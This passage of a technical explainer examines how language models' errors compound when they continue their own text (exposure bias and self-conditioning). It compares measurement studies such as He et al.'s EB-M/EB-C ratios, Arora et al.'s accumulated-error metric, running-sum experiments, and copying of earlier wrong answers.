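Forcing a wrong first token still has an effect of 0.58 on the model's output after 50 tokens. In real text, the effect of the same token would be practically zero by then, so nearly all of the 0.58 is excess sensitivity.

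## Comparing output after real and after self-generated text

The recovery rates in the two-state example were invented. To measure what a model does in practice, researchers have to compare its behaviour after real text with its behaviour after its own text. The two studies that reached opposite conclusions about exposure bias made this comparison differently. He and colleagues switched between real and model-generated prefixes, while Arora and colleagues added up a model's errors over long outputs. Both groups tested small models that are now several years old, but papers from 2026 still use Arora and colleagues' measure.

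Other researchers had explained exposure bias without measuring it. Florian Schmidt's *Generalization in Generation* treated it as a failure to generalise. In 2020, Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich discussed a possible link between exposure bias and hallucination in machine translation, where hallucination means fluent output that the source sentence doesn't support. Arora and colleagues object that neither paper shows directly that the failures it describes are caused by exposure bias.

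### Swapping the prefix

If a model's own text in the prefix does harm, replacing it with real text should improve what comes next. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea with a transformer trained on wiki-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with about 100 million words. The model continued four kinds of prefix: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and words drawn at random.

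One test article was about an air force officer named Frank Headlam. After 100 words of the real article, the model wrote that Headlam was captain of a squadron recently withdrawn from France. After 100 words of its own text, it wrote that he was chief flying instructor at "Moth City". After shuffled words, it wrote that a Wing Commander Marais replaced him in October 1942. All three continuations read like Wikipedia, and He and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in quality between the first two.

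To put a number on this, they defined a ratio called EB-M:

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score of continuations after real prefixes}}{\text{score of continuations after the model's own prefixes}}$$

A value of 1.05 means that real prefixes improve the score by 5 percent. The "M" stands for "marginal", because the score is based on the continuations alone, regardless of whether they fit the prefix. He and colleagues mainly used BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences, in this case up to three words long, a text shares with a set of reference texts.

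The model was a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a transformer designed for long contexts. It was trained on half of the wiki-103 training text, and the other half provided the references. Each trial started with 20 tokens of a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens that was either real or generated. The model then generated 20 more tokens for scoring. Each BLEU ratio came from ten runs of 10,000 samples.

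EB-M was between 0.998 and 1.003, so using real rather than self-generated prefixes made practically no difference. Four other scores, two of them for diversity, gave ratios of at most 1.008. None clearly rose as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 tokens, and He and colleagues saw the same pattern at 80 and 100 tokens.

EB-M has a flaw that they acknowledge. After the first token of a continuation, the model is conditioning on its own text even when the prefix was real, so both halves of the ratio contain some exposure bias. Their other measure, EB-C, avoids this by examining a single token:

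$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{model}}\; d(P_s, Q_s)}{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{real text}}\; d(P_s, Q_s)}$$

Here $P_s$ is the true distribution of the next token after prefix $s$, $Q_s$ is the model's distribution, and $d$ is a distance between them. The "C" stands for "conditional", since the comparison depends on the prefix. He and colleagues used total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence.

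The stand-in for the true distribution was a 16-layer model. It generated a training set about as large as the original, on which they trained a 4-layer model. The table gives the range of each ratio over prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens. For shuffled text, the ratio compares the result after shuffled prefixes with the result after intact ones. (The two total variation figures for shuffled text follow from the average distances that He and colleagues report.)

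| Prefix | EB-M (BLEU) | EB-C (total variation) | EB-C (Jensen–Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | 0.998–1.003 | 1.001–1.010 | 1.011–1.027 |
| Shuffled real text | 1.059–1.102 | 1.53–1.55 | 1.87–1.89 |

The model's own text increased the error in its next prediction by at most 3 percent, again without a rising trend. Shuffled text increased the error by more than 50 percent on one measure and by almost 90 percent on the other. He et al. conclude that a model's own text differs from real text but stays within the model's "comfort zone".

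Five people also rated each continuation from 0 to 5 for quality and for consistency with the preceding text. Continuations of real prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 points higher on quality than continuations of model-generated prefixes, and 0.11 to 0.13 points (3 to 4 percent) higher on consistency. Some of the consistency gap is unavoidable, because it is hard to write a consistent continuation of a confused passage.

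### Recovery of style and change of content

He et al. then tested recovery. After a shuffled prefix, they let the model write a stretch of text that they did not score and measured only the quality of what followed. The loss of quality shrank as the unscored stretch grew longer. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it prevents errors from building up.

In the two-state example, this corresponds to a recovery rate well above zero. It is good evidence against the worst case behind the $T^2\epsilon$ bound, in which the first mistake spoils everything after it. This test also damaged the prefix much more than an ordinary mistake would, since every word was out of place.

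But the prefix can still affect the content of a continuation after quality recovers. One published sample begins with the opening of the Wikipedia article on "Angel of Death", a song by the metal band Slayer. The real article places the song on the 1986 album *Reign in Blood*, and the model's continuation mentions that album. When the model wrote the prefix itself, it invented a 2004 album called "Blood Rush", and its continuation had the song released as a single in 2005. The style of this text hadn't degraded, but its content followed from the invented album.

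Such a change would barely affect BLEU, because a sentence about a single released in 2005 shares as many short phrases with Wikipedia as a sentence about 1986. EB-C doesn't count it as an error either if the stand-in for real text would also continue with 2005. A sensible writer continuing the "Blood Rush" passage might well do the same. The results therefore show that a model's predictions are nearly as accurate after its own text as after real text, but not that its outputs converge after different openings.

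Both ratios average over ordinary prefixes, whereas excess sensitivity compares two particular openings, so the ratios don't measure it directly either. A low average means that exposure bias adds little to the errors that make excess sensitivity possible, at least over 60 tokens, though a rare opening could still be an exception.

### Limits of the prefix-swapping test

BLEU is not very sensitive to changes in the prefix. Shuffling the words of a 20-word prefix lowered it only from 0.392 to 0.371, although people would find the shuffled prefix unreadable, so BLEU could easily miss a smaller disturbance. EB-C is stronger evidence because it responded clearly to shuffling but stayed close to 1 for the model's own text.

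However, the 4-layer model in the EB-C test was weak. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 84 on real Wikipedia text, compared with 24 for the model it was imitating. The total variation distance between the two models' predictions was already about 0.3 after "real" prefixes, and the model's own prefixes added at most 0.003. For a better model, with a distance of 0.03, the same addition would give a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.01. It is unknown whether the addition would stay the same, so a weak model's ratio is poor evidence of a strong model's ratio.

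A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that the text is good. He and colleagues point out that a model which ignores its prefix and draws every word independently would easily pass their test. They also tried text GANs, which are generators trained to fool a second network that is trained to distinguish real from generated text. ScratchGAN, which trains without teacher forcing, mostly had EB-C values below 1, so its predictions were better after its own text than after real text. But its developers acknowledged that it performed worse than a model trained in the standard way.

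He and colleagues also argue that a large EB-C is unlikely to arise from standard training at all. They construct an example with two-token texts made of "A" and "B", where all four combinations are equally common in the data. The model starts with "A" 90 percent of the time. After "A", it gives the next "A" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.4, and after "B" it makes no error. (The preprint prints 0.5 for the model's probability, but its results require an error of 0.4.) The average error is then

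$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2 \;\text{ after real prefixes,} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36 \;\text{ after the model's own,}$$

and EB-C is 1.8. Their objection to such a model is that if it predicts better after "B", it has probably seen more examples that begin with "B", and it should then produce "B" more often as well.

This is plausible for a model that samples from its own distribution, because training fits common prefixes best and the model also tends to generate common prefixes. The same reasoning doesn't apply to other decoding rules. Greedy decoding would begin every text in the example with "A", whatever the data contained. The average error after the model's own prefixes would then be 0.4, and the ratio would be 2.

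### Accumulated error against an oracle

Arora and colleagues studied several decoding rules and much longer outputs. Their measure starts from the two totals that compare a model's loss on real prefixes and on its own. Let $R(l)$ be the total error over the first $l$ tokens when the prefixes are the model's own, and let $\epsilon(l)$ be the average error per token when the prefixes are real. Then

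$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l)}{\epsilon(l)} \qquad\qquad \text{\%ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100$$

AccErr is the total error over $l$ generated tokens divided by the average per-token error on real prefixes. If self-generated prefixes add no error, AccErr equals $l$. Excess accumulated error is the percentage by which AccErr exceeds $l$. For example, a model that averages 0.5 nats of error per token on real prefixes has a baseline of 50 nats over 100 tokens. If its total error is 65 nats, AccErr is 130 and the excess is 30 percent.

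Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters, and used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on wiki-103 as the oracle. They prompted the test model with the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages from the wiki-103 training text, and it continued each prompt to a maximum length of 512 tokens.

The next table shows the excess error for each decoding rule, with two measures of text quality. Beam search, here with a width of five, extends the five most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the best one at the end. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens.

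| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 | 10,966 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 | 7,833 |
| Top-p sampling (0.94) | 49% | 0.22 | 22,582 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 | 23,729 |
| Top-k sampling (100) | 35% | 0.17 | 26,251 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 | 28,739 |

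Arora and colleagues also report that the excess percentage grows almost linearly with length. They call the growth of the total error near-quadratic, which is too strong a description of their own results. In one graph, greedy decoding reaches an excess of just over 70 percent. If the excess grows linearly to that level over about 460 generated tokens, it is 35 percent at 230. Doubling the length then multiplies the total error by $2 \times 1.70/1.35$, or about 2.5, whereas quadratic growth would multiply it by 4. AccErr at the end is about 780, while the quadratic limit is more than 200,000. The total error grows faster than the length of the text, but it is much closer to the case with no accumulation than to the worst case.

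### What the spread between decoding rules implies

Every row of the table comes from the same GPT-2 model, with the same error on real prefixes. Changing only the decoding rule can move the measured excess from 25 to 70 percent, so GPT-2 has no single level of exposure bias.

Greedy decoding and beam search produce text that is very unlike samples from the model. For example, greedy decoding continued an article about a naval blockade by repeating that the British and the Americans broke it on 23 December. Sampling would rarely produce such a loop, because it could choose a different word at each repetition. Even a model with perfect probabilities would produce text unlike most real text if it always chose the most probable word instead of sampling, so the gap between greedy prefixes and real ones is partly due to the decoding rule. Of all the figures, the 39 percent for plain sampling comes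 closest to isolating the effect of training on real prefixes.

Since the decoding rule doesn't change the average error on real prefixes, Arora and colleagues argue that modelling and training can't be responsible for the degenerate text, and that the accumulated error probably is. But that average doesn't measure how badly a model predicts after a repetitive prefix, which also depends on its training.

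The direction of causation is also unclear. Arora and colleagues read the table as evidence that lower exposure bias leads to more coherent text. But the decoding rule could cause the repetition directly, and the repetitive prefixes could then raise the measured error. Beam search has the largest excess error although its output is less repetitive than that of greedy decoding, which suggests that excess error and repetition don't measure the same thing.

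The sampling results are harder to explain. A temperature of 1.2 makes unlikely words more common, which should take the prefix further from real text, yet it gives the lowest excess. Arora et al. suggest that some randomness keeps the text out of contexts that lead to loops. The model and the oracle may also agree more after a disorderly prefix because both spread their predictions over many words. Top-p sampling, which removes unlikely words, has a larger excess than plain sampling, although He et al. had expected such rules to hide exposure bias by improving the prefix.

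### Why the verdicts differ

Dividing the total error on the model's own prefixes by the total on real prefixes gives $1 + \text{\%ExAccErr}/100$. This is the same kind of ratio as EB-C, except that it sums over positions and uses KL divergence. For plain sampling, Arora and colleagues found a ratio of 1.39, while He and colleagues found ratios between 1.00 and 1.03.

Part of the difference comes from length. If the excess for plain sampling also grows linearly, reaching 39 percent after 460 tokens, it is only about 5 percent over the first 60. The error at the 60th token, which EB-C measures, would be about 10 percent above the baseline. An experiment that stops at 60 or 100 tokens could easily miss slow growth, although 10 percent is still several times what He and colleagues found.

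The choice of distance measure also matters. Suppose that only two tokens can follow a real prefix, and the oracle gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the model gives each 0.5. After a repetitive prefix, the oracle gives another repetition a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.999.

| Prefix | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.08 nats | 0.20 |
| Repetitive | 0.37 nats | 0.10 |

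The model's error after the repetitive prefix is more than four times as large when measured by KL divergence, but half as large when measured by total variation. KL divergence heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to continuations that are possible under the oracle, and a model stuck in a loop does this. Both distances are valid measures of error, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same predictions.

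Finally, the two studies differed in how the tested model related to the reference model. He et al. trained their small model on text generated by the reference model, so both had the same kind of text as their target. Arora et al. compared a general GPT-2 with a reference version specialised in Wikipedia. After a long stretch of a real article, the general model has enough context to predict Wikipedia-style text. After its own text, which may have moved towards the style of a news site, it is less likely to do so, while the specialised model may continue to predict encyclopedia text. Their predictions would then differ more even if the text were perfectly coherent, and the measure would count the difference as exposure bias.

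A bias in the other direction is also possible, because the prompts came from the text used to fine-tune the oracle. If the oracle had partly memorized those passages, its predictions on real prefixes would be unusually sharp, which would make the baseline error too high and the excess percentage too low. The paper's results don't show which effect is larger.

Even if the larger figure is accurate, exposure bias explains less than half of the error. With an excess of 39 percent, the model would have made $1/1.39$, or 72 percent, of the error on real prefixes too. For greedy decoding, the share is 62 percent.

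### The same measure in 2026

Distillation researchers have adopted excess accumulated error, with the teacher model as the oracle. This simplifies the comparison, because the student's goal is to reproduce the teacher, so the teacher's samples can serve as the "real" text. However, the metric doesn't count mistakes that the student shares with the teacher.

In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to models that answer questions about images. The students contained language models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the teachers had about 7 to 8 billion. They set aside 1,000 training examples with responses of more than 100 tokens for the measurement. Students trained by ordinary fine-tuning, or by matching the teacher's next-token probabilities on fixed text, quickly reached an excess of about 30 percent and stayed there. A student trained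 by the paper's method, which also matches the teacher's predictions one step after a token the student chose, stayed between −10 and 10 percent.

An excess of 30 percent is comparable to GPT-2's 39 percent under plain sampling, but unlike GPT-2's, it stays constant as the text gets longer. Total error therefore grows in proportion to length, at 1.3 times the baseline rate, as in the two-state example once recovery balances new errors. The type of task may also help keep the excess constant, since the image and the question remain in the prefix and keep the answer from drifting far.

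The negative values mean that the student was closer to the teacher after its own text than after the teacher's. Chen and colleagues treat the early negative values as a sign that their method works, but they write in their appendix that negative values suggest exposure bias is still present. Under either interpretation, the values show that a model can fall below the supposed lower limit of $T\epsilon$ in practice.

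In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) distilled GPT-2 and Llama models by matching the predictions implied by the student's intermediate layers as well as its final ones. They report less excess error than with standard distillation, even though the student never trains on its own output. Its answers also improved. The smallest student, with 120 million parameters, raised its average overlap with reference answers from 17.2 to 21.1 on a 100-point scale. The new objective could have improved the answers and reduced the excess error independently, so the results don't show that one caused the other.

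### Noise that lowers the loss

All these measurements need an outside reference, either human text or another model. *When Noise Lowers the Loss* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows how a much simpler measure, a low loss assigned by the model to a sequence, can fail as a sign of quality in models that generate music.

Music models such as MusicGen work like language models, with tokens that represent short slices of sound. Li, Liu and Wang took 15-second pieces of 750 tokens, replaced a stretch starting at the fifth second with white noise, and computed the loss of the whole sequence under MusicGen models with 300 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Replacing 5 tokens, a tenth of a second, left the loss almost unchanged. Longer stretches, up to 200 tokens, lowered the loss, and longer noise lowered it more. YuE, another music model, showed the same trend on songs from MusicGen's training data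 and on classical pieces. On music that YuE generated itself, the length of the noise made no significant difference, but every noisy version had a lower loss than the clean one.

The loss at each token explains the result. It rises sharply for about 5 tokens when the noise begins, because noise is unexpected after music. It then falls and stays low, since steady noise is easier to predict than a melody. When the music returns, the loss fluctuates around its normal level. As a hypothetical example, if the loss were 4 nats per token on music, 9 on each of the first 5 tokens of noise and 3 on each later token of noise, replacing 5 tokens of music with noise would raise the total loss by 25 nats, but replacing 200 would lower it by 170.

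Noise has its own statistical properties, so the researchers also shuffled segments of the music itself. Shuffling short segments raised the loss, but shuffling long ones left the total loss almost unchanged, even though it destroyed the order of the piece.

Li and colleagues connect these results to exposure bias. The connection is indirect, because they supplied every token of the sequences they scored and the model did not continue from its own mistakes. They measured how a model adapts to an abnormal prefix. The model briefly assigns the abnormal material low probability, then predicts more of the same.

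A language model stuck in a loop can assign a high probability to every further repetition, so the loop would score very well under the model's own loss. An oracle that is also a language model may have the same weakness. After three sentences about the blockade, a fine-tuned GPT-2 probably assigns a high probability to a fourth. To the extent that it does, the measured error will be small, even though a human writer would have moved on.

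## How mistakes in the history lead to more mistakes

The music models in the last experiment gave a high probability to more noise after a short stretch of white noise. Language models respond to mistakes in a similar way. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer from its prefix what kind of text it is continuing. A prefix with several wrong answers looks like the work of someone who gets answers wrong, so another wrong answer becomes more likely. The same inference applies when the model wrote the wrong answers itself, so its own earlier mistakes lead it to make more. This tendency is called self-conditioning.

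### Mistakes as evidence about the writer

Suppose that 99 percent of the answer sheets in some training data come from careful writers, who get 1 percent of their answers wrong. The other 1 percent come from careless writers, who get half of them wrong. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives the first answer a 1.5 percent chance of being wrong. If the first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

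$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{one mistake}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

and the chance that the next answer is also wrong rises to 17 percent. After two mistakes in a row it is 48 percent. Correct answers have the opposite effect. Each one roughly halves the odds that the writer is careless, so six correct answers after a single mistake bring the prediction back to slightly below where it started.

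*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) connects self-conditioning with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In both cases, the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. Developers want this when the examples are correct, but the model also picks up a pattern of mistakes in the same way.

The model in the example models its data perfectly, so none of its sensitivity to a first mistake is excess sensitivity. If a real model gets the first answer wrong because it is bad at arithmetic, that mistake is a modeling error, but the higher error rate afterwards may still match the data.

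### When a model's own choices count as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, examined what happens when a model trained to predict an expert's actions starts choosing its own. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records that leave out what the expert knew learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

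When the model acts alone, it has no information and picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the true chance is one half. In the notation of causal inference,

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The "do" marks an action that someone chose without the expert's knowledge. Such an action says nothing about where the prize is.

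An early choice can reinforce itself. Suppose there are five slot machines, and the best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. If the model plays machine 3 and mistakes its choice for the expert's, the odds that machine 3 is best, compared with any other machine, go up by a factor of $0.6/0.1 = 6$. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds go down by a factor of $0.75/0.25 = 3$. The odds have still doubled overall, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 each time it plays it and loses. If the model treated the choice as its own, a loss would divide the odds by three.

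Ortega and colleagues print three runs in which the model counted its own choices as evidence and three in which it didn't. In one of the first three, it played a poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In another it also settled on a poor machine, and in the third it settled on the best. When it didn't count its choices, it tried more machines and ended up mostly on the best one. These runs are only illustrations, and the printed probabilities probably didn't produce them, because under those probabilities even a model certain that machine 3 is best would play it only 60 percent of the time.

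This is consistent with the earlier result that a perfect model generates text with the right distribution. If the model also writes the outcome, it writes that the box held the prize, and the finished record looks like a real one. The problem arises when something outside the model, such as a user or the actual contents of a box, determines what comes next. More data and a better model would not help, because the records leave out what the expert knew. DAgger corrects a different kind of error, which occurs in unfamiliar situations and disappears if the learner can predict the expert exactly.

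In language, the hidden information could be a writer's intention or state of mind. The effect should be large when the text is ambiguous and, as Ortega and colleagues point out, small when the rest of the text makes that information clear.

### Length and errors in a running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues tested self-conditioning on an almost unambiguous task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total, without writing out intermediate steps.

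All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If errors were independent and accuracy constant, as in LeCun's formula, a model with 99 percent accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just an early mistake carried through the sum.

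A later turn has a longer history as well as more mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate $e$, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Let $A_1$ be the accuracy at turn 1 and $A_{100}(e)$ the accuracy at turn 100 after such a history. The total decline then splits into two parts:

$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)}_{\text{mistakes in the history}}$$

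In a hypothetical example, a model's accuracy is 99 percent at turn 1, 90 percent after 99 correct answers, and 60 percent after an equally long history in which half the answers are wrong. The length of the history accounts for 9 points of the drop, and the mistakes account for the other 30.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as it contained more mistakes. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after a history with no mistakes, and it kept falling as the error rate in the history rose. Length affected larger models less. After a correct history, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still dropped when the history contained mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues report that this effect, which they call self-conditioning, increased with model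 size.

Because the researchers controlled the history, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. The scoring could exaggerate the effect slightly, since a model that corrected a wrong total would be marked as failing. But a model that answers immediately is unlikely to recalculate a sum of 100 numbers.

It is harder to say how much of the effect is excess sensitivity. Long lists of wrong totals may be rare in training text, so that the model predicts badly after them, which would be exposure bias. Alternatively, the model may be correctly predicting that a list full of wrong totals usually continues with another wrong total. The results for larger models fit this second explanation better, because a better model of text should pick up such a pattern more reliably. They don't settle the question, since nobody has measured how real text continues after a list like this.

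Mistakes also recur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and estimated that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates show that agents repeat their mistakes, but not that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because an agent may fail twice at the same step simply because the step is too hard for it.

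### Why thinking models were unaffected

The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the thinking may isolate each turn from earlier ones. The software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

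The same models self-conditioned when they answered without thinking. This suggests that reinforcement learning didn't remove the tendency altogether, although it may have affected only the mode used in training. The researchers also prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step and kept the reasoning from every earlier turn in the history. These models still self-conditioned, but the test can't separate the explanations because it changed both the training and the history.

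A better test would keep the earlier reasoning in the history of a model trained with reinforcement learning. If its accuracy then fell as mistakes increased, isolation would be the likelier explanation. The reverse test would delete the earlier reasoning of a model that learned to think only by imitating written examples. If mistakes did not affect that model, reinforcement learning would not be necessary for this resistance.

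Removing old turns from the history also helped. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for more turns when its context included only the most recent ones, and shorter windows worked better. Old turns can be removed because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. But a short window both shortens the history and removes earlier mistakes, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone. Asking models to check their earlier totals before answering was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, until the extra text filled their context, and made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models.

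### Copying an earlier answer

In the running-sum task, the correct total changes each time, so a model can't make the same mistake twice by copying. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, studied cases where a model can copy an earlier mistake. They asked a model a question after a history in which either the user had suggested a wrong answer or the assistant had given one, up to ten times, and nobody had objected.

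On 43 spatial reasoning problems, a wrong suggestion from the user reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 39 percent on average, and wrong answers from the assistant reduced it by 37 percent. On controversial claims, the assistant's earlier turns influenced the models more than the user's did. The models reversed their usual position in 28 percent of responses when the assistant had taken the opposite side earlier in the conversation, in 18 percent when the user had, and in less than 5 percent without such a history.

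Accuracy fell further when the history repeated a wrong answer more times. Among three small open models, one earlier wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10 to 42 percent, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24 to 62 percent. Most of the new mistakes copied the wrong answer in the history. On a set of four-option science questions, a model choosing a wrong option at random would match that answer one time in three. After ten repetitions, the seven small models tested matched it in 75 to 99 percent of their wrong answers.

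The researchers picked these wrong answers at random from the options, so many were answers the model would rarely have given. A model's accuracy on a question without a history correlated only weakly with its accuracy after wrong answers, and the correlation generally weakened with more repetitions.

Correct or harmless answers in the history also affected later responses, making them less varied. Across 50 attempts at an open-ended question, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave 49 different responses on average, but it gave only eight after a history that repeated the same response five times. The models therefore seem to copy whatever the history contains, which lowers accuracy when the history contains mistakes.

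Some of this dependence on earlier answers could be reasonable. A user who repeats a question without objecting to the answer may expect the same answer again, and in real text an uncontested answer is more likely to be right. A perfect model of text would therefore show some of it too, though it is hard to see why it would copy a wrong answer to a question it can solve reliably.

Nam and colleagues reduced this effect by adding wrong answers to the histories in the training examples and using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, a form of on-policy training. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy was 43 percent higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the assistant had made the mistakes, and 60 percent higher when the user had. Gemma-2-2B improved most. With three wrong answers in the history, it scored 10 percent on a test about what people know and intend,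 compared with 29 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69.5 percent after training with added mistakes. Qwen3-4B did not improve on logical reasoning when the assistant had given the wrong answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often helped little. With three wrong assistant answers in the history, Qwen2.5-3B scored 40.2 percent on logical reasoning before training and 39.5 percent after. This counts against the idea that rewarding correct answers is enough to remove self-conditioning, although these models are small and none is a thinking model.

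The improvement also didn't reliably extend to models that made several attempts in a row with their own failures in the history. A model can ignore a misleading answer and still be unable to solve the problem. Training on histories in which every earlier answer is wrong could also teach a model to avoid any answer it has already given, including correct ones.

### A wrong value carried forward

One mistake can affect every later answer without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a long list of records to process one at a time. Each answer had to include a counter that went up by one, and the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

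Serval then changed the counter in one of the model's own answers, at about step 100, to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the answers were still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule would count every uncorrected answer after the change as right, because each adds one to the previous value. In terms of the two-state example, the recovery rate was close to zero but the model made no further mistakes. The instructions told the model to carry the count forward, so continuing from the wrong value was sensible.

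Irrelevant text could also disturb the counter. When Serval put a block of it before every message, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. It went wrong in none when an exact reminder followed the block, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length followed instead. When the 15 affected runs received a single reminder just after the first mistake, only 4 stayed correct to the end.

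Serval also found that accuracy can decline without any earlier mistakes. The model had to recognise record codes it had already seen. Among steps with an error-free history on one machine, it failed 3 times in 2,682 before step 200 and 5 times in 385 after it. The failure counts are small, and the hardest cases, codes repeated after 150 or more steps, could occur only late in the list.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, showed that a single earlier answer can change how a model interprets new evidence. They studied models that identify a speaker's emotion from a stream of short audio clips and receive their previous answer as part of the next prompt. For 120 clips, they kept the audio fixed and inserted each of six emotions in turn as the previous answer. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell from 72.5 percent with no previous answer to 30.4 percent with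 an inserted one. When the inserted emotion was wrong, the model adopted it 71 percent of the time, though this rate ranged from 5 to 98 percent depending on the emotion. Telling the model to ignore the previous answer did not solve the problem.

The history was still useful. On ambiguous clips, a correct previous answer raised accuracy by 17 to 41 points, depending on the model and data. The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to keep the previous answer out of the prompt, let the model judge the audio alone, and combine its judgement with the history afterwards. If $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the model gives emotion $y$ from the audio alone, the combined probability is

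$$p_t(y) \propto q_t(y)\,\Big[\rho\, p_{t-1}(y) + \frac{1-\rho}{K-1}\big(1-p_{t-1}(y)\big)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the number of emotions and $\rho$ is the probability that the emotion has stayed the same. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.8 and the previous clips made anger 90 percent likely, with 2 percent for each of the other five emotions. If the new clip alone gives 90 percent for sadness and 2 percent for everything else, the result is 72 percent for sadness. If the clip is unclear, with 40 percent for sadness, 30 percent for anger and the rest shared equally, the result is 85 percent for anger. The history then matters most when the audio is weakest, and it can't change what the model reports from the audio itself. In tests with four models and two sets of recordings, the full method gave the best accuracy in all eight combinations.

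### Whether the opening turns matter most

None of these experiments isolated the effect of mistakes in the opening turns. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of mistakes in the whole history, and Nam and colleagues put the same answer in every earlier turn. Serval made the change at around step 100, and the speech experiment changed only the answer just before the current one.

An early mistake could still do the most damage, even if a model gives equal weight to mistakes anywhere in its history. Suppose that the chance of a mistake in the next turn is $a + b f_t$, where $f_t$ is the share of wrong answers in the first $t$ turns. Compare two conversations, one with a mistake in turn 1 and one without. The expected difference in their number of mistakes, $D_t$, starts at 1 and grows according to

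$$D_{t+1} = D_t\left(1 + \frac{b}{t}\right)$$

If $b$ is 0.5, a mistake in turn 1 leads on average to about 10 further mistakes by turn 100. A mistake in turn 50 leads to about 0.4, because it is a smaller share of the history and fewer turns remain. The mistake in turn 1 raises the chance of another by 50 percentage points in turn 2, 18 in turn 11 and 6 in turn 101. This effect fades much more slowly than in the two-state example. A sliding window would eventually remove the mistake from the context.

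*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about early turns. Laban and Hayashi split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In a maths problem, for example, the first message asks how long it will take to make enough snowballs, and later ones give the rate, the target and the number that melt. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the model received all the pieces in a single message, it kept 95 percent of the original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

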